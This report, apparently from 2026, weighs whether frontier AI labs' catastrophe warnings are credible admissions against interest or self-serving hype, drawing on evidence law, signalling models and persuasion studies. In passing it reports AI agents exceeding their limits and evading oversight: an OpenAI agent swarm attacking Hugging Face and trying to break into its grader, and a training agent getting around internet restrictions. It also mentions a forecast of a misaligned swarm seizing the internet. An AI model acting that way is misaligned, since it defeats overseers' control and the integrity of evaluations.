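# AI Companies' Warnings of Catastrophe: Admissions Against Interest or Bids for Advantage

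## Who issues the warnings, and what they stand to gain or lose

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say publicly that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Some people treat these warnings as unusually good evidence, because a company has little obvious reason to frighten people about its own product. Others treat them as advertising, or as lobbying for rules that suit the companies. The dispute is largely about incentives, so it matters who is speaking, what exactly they claim, and what they gain or lose if people believe them.

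A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The term covers Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), and Google. Most observers would add Meta and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now owns the model developer xAI.

When people at these companies speak of catastrophic risk, they usually mean one of three dangers. An AI system might escape its operators' control. Somebody might use AI to make a weapon, and the kind discussed most often is biological. Or attackers, human or automated, might launch a cyberattack that disables services whole countries rely on. The size of the harm varies even more than the kind. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from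 a single incident. Other warnings concern human extinction, and a reader can accept a claim of the first size without accepting one of the second.

In this report, a warning is a public statement by a lab, its leaders or its staff that AI could cause catastrophic harm. A reassurance is a statement from the same sources that a danger is absent, small or under control. One text can contain both. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a message that named misuse, economic disruption and loss of control as serious risks. He then promised that the company would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The list of risks is a warning and the promise is a reassurance,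 and a reader may believe one more than the other.

The public record begins, for practical purposes, in the spring of 2023. That March, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking for a moratorium on more powerful systems, which Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, compares with the alarm of 2026. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement contained no date and no proposal for a law. Later warnings were more detailed. In January 2026 Amodei wrote a 38-page essay about a danger that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised as civilisation-level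 damage. In a June policy essay he called public concern justified, and The Decoder noted that Anthropic had filed a draft for its share sale early that month. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a post saying that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic's share-sale prospectus came in October, and on 30 November Amodei set out principles for an AI law, as *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German market commentary, reported.

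### The September 2026 essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is a good example because it contains four kinds of statement, and Amodei has a different interest in each.

Amodei writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He says this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, is starting to happen at Anthropic as well as elsewhere. He also describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that was grading them. Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage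 was minimal, but he says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

An investor may hear the claim about self-improvement as good news, and a regulator as a reason to step in. The account of the incident embarrasses a competitor. The sentence about Anthropic's own incidents most plainly hurts the speaker, but he links to Anthropic's earlier account of them, so repeating it did him little further harm. Outsiders can check much of this part. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings.

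Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with greater capabilities and a similar degree of misalignment (that is, aims that depart from what its developers intended) could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, hundreds of times California's threshold. The period runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can check the forecast yet. It will be hard to check even then, because Amodei wrote only that such a swarm could have this ability, and if no attack occurs he can credit the precautions he asked for. In the same essay, he also says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Both forecasts imply that Anthropic and its competitors are building something extremely powerful.

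His policy request has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with access close to that of an employee, a continuing place inside the company. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
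3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the problem of verifying that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed unconditionally only to the first step, and it asked governments to require the same of other labs. That step is a burden because it puts people inside the company who may report its failures. The other two steps bind Anthropic only if other labs join. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that a coordinated version would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Those terms should make the plan easier for rivals to accept, but they also mean that Amodei would be giving up less than the word "slow" suggests.

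Finally, he writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks, and has tried to put prudence before profit, even when this brought accusations of hype or of regulatory capture (rules or regulators serving the regulated industry at the public's expense). Although this passage is part of a warning, it is a reassurance that favours the speaker, so even someone who thinks lab warnings deserve extra belief has no reason to extend it here.

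### What each speaker has at stake

The best figures are for Anthropic, which had to publish them to sell shares. OpenAI is still private, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) described it as the industry's next major listing. The greater detail about Anthropic comes from disclosure rules and does not suggest that its people have more mixed motives than those at other companies.

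Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The company sold its shares at $83. On 3 December they reached $122.18, which gave it a market value of about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Many outlets gave a first-day value of $2 trillion, but that figure is fully diluted, meaning it also counts shares that staff and others have yet to receive.

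A company of this kind can gain from alarm if investors and customers conclude that a dangerous model must also be a capable one, or if governments respond with rules that it already meets. It can also lose a great deal. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, so a frightened customer can cut its spending at once, and Financial Express reported that the five largest supply about a quarter of revenue. Anthropic has also committed nearly $900 billion to computing capacity, according to The Korea Times, and a strict slowdown would make those commitments harder to pay for. Past warnings could also help plaintiffs argue that a developer knew of the danger. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

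The company has different incentives in a legal filing. American securities law requires a firm selling shares to disclose the risks that matter to investors, who can sue over what it leaves out. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, which protects the company even if it puts off some buyers. But the company also has a reason to sound like an ordinary business, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thinks it plays down the danger for that reason.

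Amodei held 237,259,602 shares after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $29 billion at the price of 3 December, and each $1 rise in the share price adds $237 million to his wealth on paper. Between the low of $73.85 on 25 November and the high eight days later, his holding gained more than $11 billion. He and the other six founders have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, though Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, points out that the pledge is not legally binding. If Amodei keeps it, his private interest shrinks to a little under $6 billion. Each founder also sold about $280 million worth of shares in the offering.

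Control matters to him as well as money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions, while a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. Strict regulation would take some decisions away from the founders, but when governments write the rules, they may consult an executive who warned early.

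Current employees own shares too. The Korea Times reported that the listing was set to create thousands of paper millionaires. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, has about 9.5 million shares, nearly all of them as options. But unlike Amodei, a researcher who posts a warning gets hardly any of whatever value alarm adds to the company, because one researcher's post seldom moves the share price. The researcher also bears all of the risk to their own job and friendships at work.

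Former employees like Coxon no longer depend on the company's goodwill. They may still own shares, and so profit if the company does, or they may have given up shares by leaving early. Some gain an audience or a new career from speaking out. Readers can therefore tell little about a former employee's interests without knowing what that person kept and gave up.

Those who deny or play down the danger also have stakes. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, though in 2025 he accepted that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Meta has released many models for anyone to download, which strict safety laws could limit. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." He has since left to found a company that is pursuing an alternative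 to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. He argues that those models are a dead end, which would make them both less dangerous and less valuable than his competitors claim.

Jensen Huang ran Nvidia, which sells the chips most labs use to train their models, until the company announced his resignation in November 2026. *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* (Bell, 2026) noted that he had a more positive view of AI and opposed further regulation. He owned about 3.61% of a company worth roughly $4 trillion, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *University of Arizona grad takes helm of Nvidia*. That stake, some $140 billion, was several times Amodei's holding. A slower industry would buy fewer chips. Huang had also pressed to keep access to the Chinese market, which American security fears threatened to close.

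A company that endorses or denies a warning may be a part-owner or supplier of Anthropic as well as its rival. Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in a private placement alongside the public offering. Google competes with Anthropic and owns a large part of it. By Quiroz-Gutierrez's figures, Google's and Amazon's stakes were together worth about $316 billion the day after the listing. Musk, who responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, runs a company that Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity, Hindustan Times reported.

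### Three readings of the same words

On the against-interest reading, lab warnings deserve extra credence because they go against the interests of the people who make them. The idea comes from the law of evidence, where a statement against interest is one so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it. An executive who says his product might kill people risks regulation, lawsuits and frightened customers, so on this view he would keep quiet unless he meant it.

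If the warnings are interpreted as hype, they make a lab's products seem more powerful, which raises their value. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that investors putting record sums into AI need to believe the technology is more powerful than any before it, and that talk of extinction creates that belief whether or not the speaker intends it. Quartz similarly described Amodei's January essay as both a "positioning statement" and an assessment of threats.

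On the moat reading, warnings build support for rules that established companies can meet and their rivals cannot. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but describes his plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Karpf's main example is Amodei's proposal that governments require the whole industry to adopt the testing and auditing practices Anthropic already follows.

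## When speaking against one's interest makes a statement more credible

The legal rule behind the against-interest reading is narrower than the everyday idea. American courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of its content, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, who may have lied or misremembered. Rule 804(b)(3) in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for statements against interest, but only if the speaker is unavailable, for instance through death, illness or a refusal to testify.

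The rule counts only a speaker's loss of money, property, a legal claim against someone else, or protection from a lawsuit or prosecution. The drafting committee assumed that people make statements that damage themselves only when they have good reason to think those statements are true, according to its notes, reprinted by the US government's document service, GovInfo (2013).

The statement must also have been against the speaker's interest "when made". If an executive makes a casual remark about danger and a plaintiff uses it against him ten years later, the damages he pays do not make the remark more credible, because he did not foresee them when he spoke. Repetition can also make a warning less harmful to the speaker, since one that alarms investors the first time may have no effect on them the tenth time.

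The rule's drafters wanted it to cover statements that expose a speaker to "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace". The House Judiciary Committee removed those words because it thought such statements weren't reliable enough, and the Senate committee agreed, although it noted considerable support for keeping them. Federal courts therefore do not admit a statement under this rule just because it embarrasses the speaker. Amodei describes this kind of embarrassment when he says that his company's warnings brought accusations of hype.

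Whether a statement passes the test also depends on its setting. The drafting notes give the example of a suspect in custody who admits guilt and names somebody else. His statement may fail because he may want to win favour with the authorities, but the same words to an acquaintance would pass easily. When a statement tends to expose its speaker to criminal liability and a party offers it in a criminal case, the rule also requires corroborating circumstances. Under the committee note to the 2024 amendment, in *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, judges should consider the speaker's likely motives, the timing and spontaneity of the statement, and any independent evidence for or against it.

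This rule would not normally matter in a lawsuit against a lab, because a party's opponent can use that party's own words whether or not they went against its interest. The advocacy groups suing Anthropic could therefore quote its warnings without showing that the warnings hurt the company. The rule is useful here only as an analogy, as a detailed legal test for when harm to the speaker makes a statement more believable.

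### Mixed statements

AI labs' warnings tend to come with praise for the speaker's own caution. The Supreme Court considered a similarly mixed statement in *Williamson v. United States* (1994, FindLaw). A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris for weaving on the highway and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases in his rental car. Harris told a federal drug agent that he had got the cocaine from an unidentified Cuban, that it belonged to a man named Fredel Williamson, and that he was supposed to leave it in a dumpster. When the agent began to arrange a staged delivery, Harris retracted the story about the Cuban and the dumpster and said that Williamson had been driving ahead of him in another car and had seen the search. Harris later refused to testify, so the agent repeated his statements at Williamson's trial, which ended in a conviction.

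Six of the nine justices agreed that the exception covers only remarks that individually damage the speaker. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine would clearly qualify, because it gave up his only possible defence. His remarks about Williamson were different because a minor figure who helps catch a major one can often expect a shorter sentence. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth", she wrote, as Harris had in his first story. The Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and sent the case back for judges to examine the confession remark by remark.

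The other opinions differ over how much of Harris's statement to admit. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with three colleagues, would have excluded all of it. The police had caught him with the drugs, so a denial was unlikely to succeed and confessing did him little further harm, while his story as a whole made him look like the lesser criminal. Justice Anthony Kennedy, with two colleagues, would have admitted neutral remarks that accompany a damaging one, such as the name of an accomplice. But he too would have excluded remarks so self-serving as to be unreliable, and he would have excluded the entire statement if the speaker had a significant motive to seek lenient treatment. No justice thought that a self-serving claim becomes more believable because it accompanies a confession.

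A lab might say, in effect, "our product is dangerous, and we are the careful ones". Under the majority's approach, a listener should judge the two claims separately. The admission of danger may deserve extra credence if it hurts the company, but the claim to be careful deserves none, because a careless company would also call itself careful.

Ginsburg's approach is harsher, and in some cases it fits better. Nobody pays extra for a careful supplier of a harmless product, so a company's claim that its product is dangerous can raise the value of its claim to be careful. Both claims are then part of one sales argument, and the listener should not treat the admission of danger as a sacrifice. How closely the claims are tied depends on what the company says is dangerous. "Our model broke into another company's computers" reflects badly on the speaker, while "AI is dangerous" applies to the whole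 industry and can make the speaker look better than everybody else.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Unlike a judge, who must either admit a statement or exclude it, an ordinary listener can believe it more or less strongly. Economists have studied what makes people more or less believable. In 1973 Michael Spence explained how an employer can learn something from a job applicant's degree even if the course taught nothing useful. Able people find studying easier, so they are more willing to do it, and the employer can use the degree to identify them. A costly signal is an act that is informative because someone without the relevant quality or belief would not find it worth doing.

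For warnings it is simplest to let the gain vary instead of the cost. Call the gain to a sincere believer from being heeded *B*, the gain to a non-believer *b*, and the cost of warning *c*. The warning separates the two speakers only when

*b* < *c* < *B*

Suppose being heeded is worth $10 million to the believer and $2 million to the non-believer. If the warning costs $5 million, the believer speaks, the non-believer keeps quiet, and a listener can tell them apart. At $1 million both speak, and at $12 million neither does. To be credible, then, a warning has to cost more than being heeded is worth to a non-believer, but less than it is worth to a believer.

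The hype and moat readings both amount to the claim that *b* is large, since an executive can collect those gains without believing the warning. If *b* is larger than *c*, the warning reveals nothing about belief. In the model, *B* also need not exceed *b*. If a non-believer gains more from being heeded than a believer does, no cost can make believers warn while non-believers stay silent.

A warning may be sincere even if the speaker loses nothing by giving it. Both believers and opportunists would give such a warning, so a listener who learns that the speaker lost nothing has one less reason to believe it, but has not shown that the speaker lied.

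Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that even statements that carry no direct penalty, true or false, can convey some information if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. Economists call such statements cheap talk. In a standard version of their model, the level of danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker knows the level and sends a message, and the listener then chooses a response. The listener wants a response that matches the danger exactly, and the speaker wants one that is 0.1 higher. If the listener took precise figures at face value, the speaker would always add 0.1, so precise figures cannot be credible. The speaker can still credibly report whether the danger is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it.

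The boundary falls at 0.3 because a speaker who sees exactly that level is indifferent between the two messages. The listener answers "low" with 0.15 and "high" with 0.65, the middle of each range, and the speaker's preferred response of 0.4 lies halfway between them. If the speaker's preferred response is 0.25 or more above the listener's, the listener learns nothing from either message and keeps his earlier beliefs.

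In this example an alarmist's "low" is more precise than his "high", because it covers less than a third of the scale. The political scientist Randall Calvert reached a related result in 1985. He showed that under certain reasonable circumstances, a rational decision-maker who relies on imperfect advice should prefer advisers with a known leaning, even if their advice is no easier to obtain. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and explained why. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to bad consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

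Suppose an adviser who likes a project recommends it 95% of the time when it is good and 60% of the time when it is bad. His approval is weak evidence that the project is good, because he usually approves even bad projects. But he opposes only 5% of good projects and 40% of bad ones, so his opposition is eight times as likely if the project is bad. A neutral adviser who judges correctly 80% of the time opposes 20% of good projects and 80% of bad ones, so his opposition is only four times as likely if the project is bad.

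Applying this to AI requires knowing which way the speaker leans, and the two sides disagree about that. If lab leaders mainly want to reassure customers and avoid regulation, a warning from them is unexpected and deserves extra weight. If they mainly want to look powerful, a warning is expected, and the surprising statement would be an admission that their models are less capable than people think. Because Jensen Huang has a stake in fast growth, a warning from him would have been more informative than another from Amodei.

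A source with a known bias can also still be worth listening to. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult two advisers. One shares the leader's politics but knows less, and the other knows more but is more biased. As the second adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first dismiss the like-minded adviser to keep the informed one truthful. The leader gives up on the informed adviser only when that bias is higher still. People inside labs can see models and incidents before outsiders do, which is a reason to tolerate some bias from them.

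### How far a warning should move a listener

In practice, the harm a warning does to the speaker never perfectly separates believers from non-believers, because some non-believers still gain enough from the warning to make it. A listener therefore has to work with probabilities. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false.

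Suppose a listener gives an alleged danger a 10% chance of being real before anyone at a lab speaks. Suppose also that lab leaders would warn of it with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.2 if it were not, so a warning is four times as likely when the danger is real. Out of 1,000 such alleged dangers, 100 are real, and the leaders warn of 80 of them. They also warn of 180 of the 900 that are not real. Since 80 of the 260 warnings are correct, a listener who hears one should raise the estimate to about 31%.

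Next suppose that a speaker who sees no danger would still warn with probability 0.6, because alarm helps the share price or the company's lobbying. There are now 540 false warnings alongside the 80 correct ones, so the chance that a given warning is correct is only about 13%. The wording may be exactly the same as before, but the warning is less credible because the speaker would give it more often without cause.

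| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5% |

The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI companies, but they show what each side has to establish. A defender of lab warnings has to show that labs would seldom give warnings they didn't believe. A critic who wants to dismiss the warnings entirely has to show that labs would give them just as often if there were no danger, as in the third row. Showing that the speaker profits isn't enough, because the listener's estimate still rises a little even when the motive is strong enough to produce warnings 60% of the time when there is no danger.

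In the last row the warning lowers the listener's estimate of the danger. That can happen if a company facing a real danger would keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, while a company without one could talk about catastrophe freely. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) studies a similar puzzle in politics, where negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's good opinion, and describes scenarios in which a rational voter could react that way. But a critic who makes this argument about AI needs evidence that labs keep quiet when the danger is real, not just an accusation of hype.

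Counting speakers can also mislead. Two independent warnings, each with a ratio of 4, would together have a ratio of 16 and raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 64%. If the second speaker only repeats the first, the estimate rises only to 31%. The lab leaders who signed the 2023 statement on extinction worked in the same industry and shared some incentives, so their signatures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

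### What persuades an audience

Psychologists have studied how listeners actually respond to statements against interest. A 1966 study by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams featured a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement, a policy that would plainly hurt him. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a psychology text, reports that he was very persuasive and attributes this to the trust people place in someone who argues against his own interest.

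Eagly, Wood and Chaiken looked more closely at the reasons in 1978. Wood's master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), describes their experiment. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk permanent damage to the river. A lawyer running for mayor argued for the environmental side. The researchers varied whether he had past ties to industry or to environmentalists, and whether he spoke to company workers or to an audience of environmentalists and people who lived off tourism.

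The speaker persuaded participants less when he took the position they expected of him. Those who expected it because of his background thought he was sincere but had a biased view of the facts, while those who expected it because of his audience thought he was insincere. Critics of AI labs make both complaints. Some say that people who work on AI all day come to overrate it, though they may be entirely sincere. Others say that executives tell investors what they want to hear.

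Wood then ran a follow-up on a different topic. She recruited 487 female psychology students and dropped the 120 who had no clear opinion on whether to restrict pornography on campus. Of the rest, 288 read an interview in which a student, Jim H., argued against the reader's view. Before the interview, some had learned that Jim strongly supported free speech, some that he opposed unlimited free speech, and some nothing about his views on it. The other 79 read only the background information about Jim and estimated how likely he was to take a given position. On a 15-point scale, they rated the expected position at 12.04 on average and the unexpected one at 4.1, so the background information had created the expectations Wood wanted.

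Readers thought Jim was less biased when he took the unexpected side, and they attributed his position more to factual evidence. The effect on their own opinions was weaker, and Wood calls it marginally significant overall. She writes in her discussion that Jim was more persuasive when he took the unexpected side, but one sentence in her results states the reverse. Readers who knew nothing about Jim's views changed their opinions about as much as either of the other groups. This replication, by one of the original researchers, modestly supports the idea that speaking against expectation persuades, but it gives little reason to think that such a speaker is more persuasive than one whose views are unknown.

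The thesis also gives a reason for caution, because the same effect can make a false claim more credible. Jim cited Scandinavian census data in both versions of the interview, to show in one that sex crimes had fallen since pornography was legalised and in the other that they had risen. The two claims cannot both be true, yet readers of either version gave the facts more credit when Jim's background suggested he would argue the opposite. These readers also remembered fewer of his arguments than readers who knew nothing about his background. Wood suggests that they paid less attention to what he said because they had a clear sign that he was unbiased. An earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite effect on memory, perhaps because it used topics that mattered more to the participants, such as their own job prospects.

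People who want to persuade can exploit this by seeming to have nothing to gain. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan describes how advertising and public relations agencies pay writers to pose online as delighted customers, with typing errors added to make them look like ordinary people. Most of the public can't check claims about frontier AI, and a speaker's apparent motives tend to matter more to listeners who have no settled view. An executive who looks troubled by his own product may therefore persuade people who have never asked whether the admission hurts his interests.

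### Conditions for extra credit

The legal rule and the signalling model ask for much the same things. A warning deserves additional belief for being against the speaker's interest only if it meets four conditions:

1. **The cost is real.** The speaker risks losing something of value, such as revenue, a job or protection from a lawsuit, compared with what would have happened if they had kept quiet. Repeating an admission that is already public rarely meets this condition.
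2. **The speaker knew of the cost at the time.** What counts is the loss they expected when they spoke. A researcher who expects to lose her job over a warning has sent a costly signal even if her employer then keeps her on, and an executive whom a market fall takes by surprise has not.
3. **The speaker bears it.** A chief executive who calls the whole industry dangerous spreads the cost over his competitors, and if they lose more than he does, his own position improves. An employee's warning may cost the employer a great deal and the employee nothing, or the reverse.
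4. **No gain outweighs it.** The gain can be influence, publicity or gentler treatment by regulators as well as money. The comparison should use what a non-believer would gain, since a warning that would pay even for a non-believer cannot show belief.

Determining which lab warnings meet these conditions requires checking the record. But even a warning that meets all of them shows only that the speaker believes it. Harris knew firsthand whether there was cocaine in his suitcases. Nobody knows firsthand whether a future AI system will escape control, so a person who gives up a fortune over such a forecast may still be wrong.

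Suppose that lab leaders would come to believe in a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it were not, perhaps because people who already fear AI are more likely to join a company that talks about safety. If only believers warn, a warning is twice as likely when the danger is real, and a listener who initially thought the danger 10% likely should raise that estimate to about 18%. If half of the nonbelievers would also warn, the listener should raise it only to 12.5%. Proof that the speaker is sincere therefore adds about six percentage points in this example. A larger sacrifice by the speaker cannot raise the estimate above 18%, because it shows only sincerity. To go higher, the listener needs to see the speaker's evidence or hear from someone who reached the same conclusion independently.

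## Which warnings have cost the speaker something

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI until April 2024. When he left, the company asked him, like other departing employees, to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, under exit terms that Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that May. Kokotajlo refused to sign. His shares were worth about $1.7 million, according to Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, and he said they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

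Piper's report embarrassed OpenAI. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and it released most former employees from their promises to stay silent. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but this doesn't weaken his case, because when he refused he could not have known that a reporter would get the policy reversed.

He did gain something later, as he now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter hostile to AI-safety campaigners, counts more than $2.5 million in grants that one philanthropic fund recommended for the project in 2024 and 2025. But that money supports an organisation, and nobody had promised it to him when he put $1.7 million at risk.

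His refusal is good evidence that he cared more about being free to criticise OpenAI than about most of his savings. It is weaker evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was. He told Roose that AI had a 70% chance of destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, but a person who put the chance at 20% might have made the same choice.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon gave up less, and critics have attacked his motives much more. He was 27 and had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that new employees receive their first shares after six months, so he left with none. Neither he nor Mills put a figure on what he lost.

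Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. He told Mills, correctly, that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but his wealth still depends partly on what investors think of AI. He gains if alarm makes frontier models look valuable and loses if it brings strict rules. Days after his post, Altman said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), which reported the remark, acknowledged that OpenAI might have planned to wait anyway.

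Coxon's larger sacrifice may be his career. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said he was leaving the industry altogether. Frontier labs pay researchers very well, though he could change his mind and go back.

Some critics think four months is too short to learn much. Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that Coxon and the researchers who supported him lack the experience and credentials to predict extinction, and that they offered no evidence for it. The complaint about evidence is fair. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would under pressure. He released no documents and described no hidden incident. His resignation suggests that he was sincere, but it gave outsiders almost nothing new to check.

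Others argue that campaigners organised the whole episode. The *Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted his own announcement, so somebody must have briefed the paper beforehand. The newsletter Amuse on X adds that three of the first people to share the post, including Kokotajlo, worked for groups that campaign on AI. It says these groups had received grant recommendations from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anybody's post.

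Pirate Wires, a technology news site, obtained an email in which a communications firm called DEY. tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September, and two people told the site that the firm was working with him. That same day, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and Coxon replied "Not at all", according to *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) in RedState, a conservative site. The article adds that he admitted gathering about ten people in a group chat to spread the post.

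Coxon gave the *Washington Post* a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. The email is from the following day, so it doesn't contradict that version, but it is hard to reconcile with his answer to Baier. *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (Althouse, 2026) quotes the *Post* as writing that those who called him a plant had "little evidence". Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that no staged campaign could draw 100 million views in a day, but people can plan the launch of a message that then spreads by itself.

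He still gave up the shares. A person who plans to resign in public has good reasons to brief a newspaper and ask friends for help, whether or not he believes what he says. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that Pirate Wires did not establish that he invented his warnings. But the coordination does make an offsetting gain more likely, since a man with friends in well-funded advocacy groups can more easily find his next job. His answer to Baier is also a reason to be careful with other claims that only he can confirm.

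### Staff who warn and stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon's post the same night and kept his job. In his reply, he agreed that people at the company believe AI could kill all humans, put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Hubinger gave up little by stating the probability, because it was close to his own chief executive's view. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Hubinger's remark about having no plan went more against his interest, because solving that problem is his team's work and he was admitting that it was not clearly on track while Anthropic prepared to sell shares. The remark also concerns Anthropic in particular, so it could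 not make the company look better than its rivals.

He may have expected Anthropic to tolerate the remark, since the company recruits people who worry about these dangers and would have looked bad if it had punished him. Staying is not a sign that he doubts the danger, because a worried employee who leaves loses any influence over how the company builds its models. But someone without his beliefs would also find it easy to stay in a well-paid job, so his conduct is weaker evidence of what he believes than Kokotajlo's is.

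In July 2026 lab employees signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which their employers endorsed. Employees who sign a letter their employer supports take no visible risk, though any who signed before knowing how their employer would respond risked a little more. The letter helps show how widely lab staff share the concern, but social pressure can lead people to sign a popular letter.

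### OpenAI's pauses

Companies can back a warning at their own expense by delaying work that would earn them money. OpenAI did this after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. For two weeks, it paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

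A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would suspend other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

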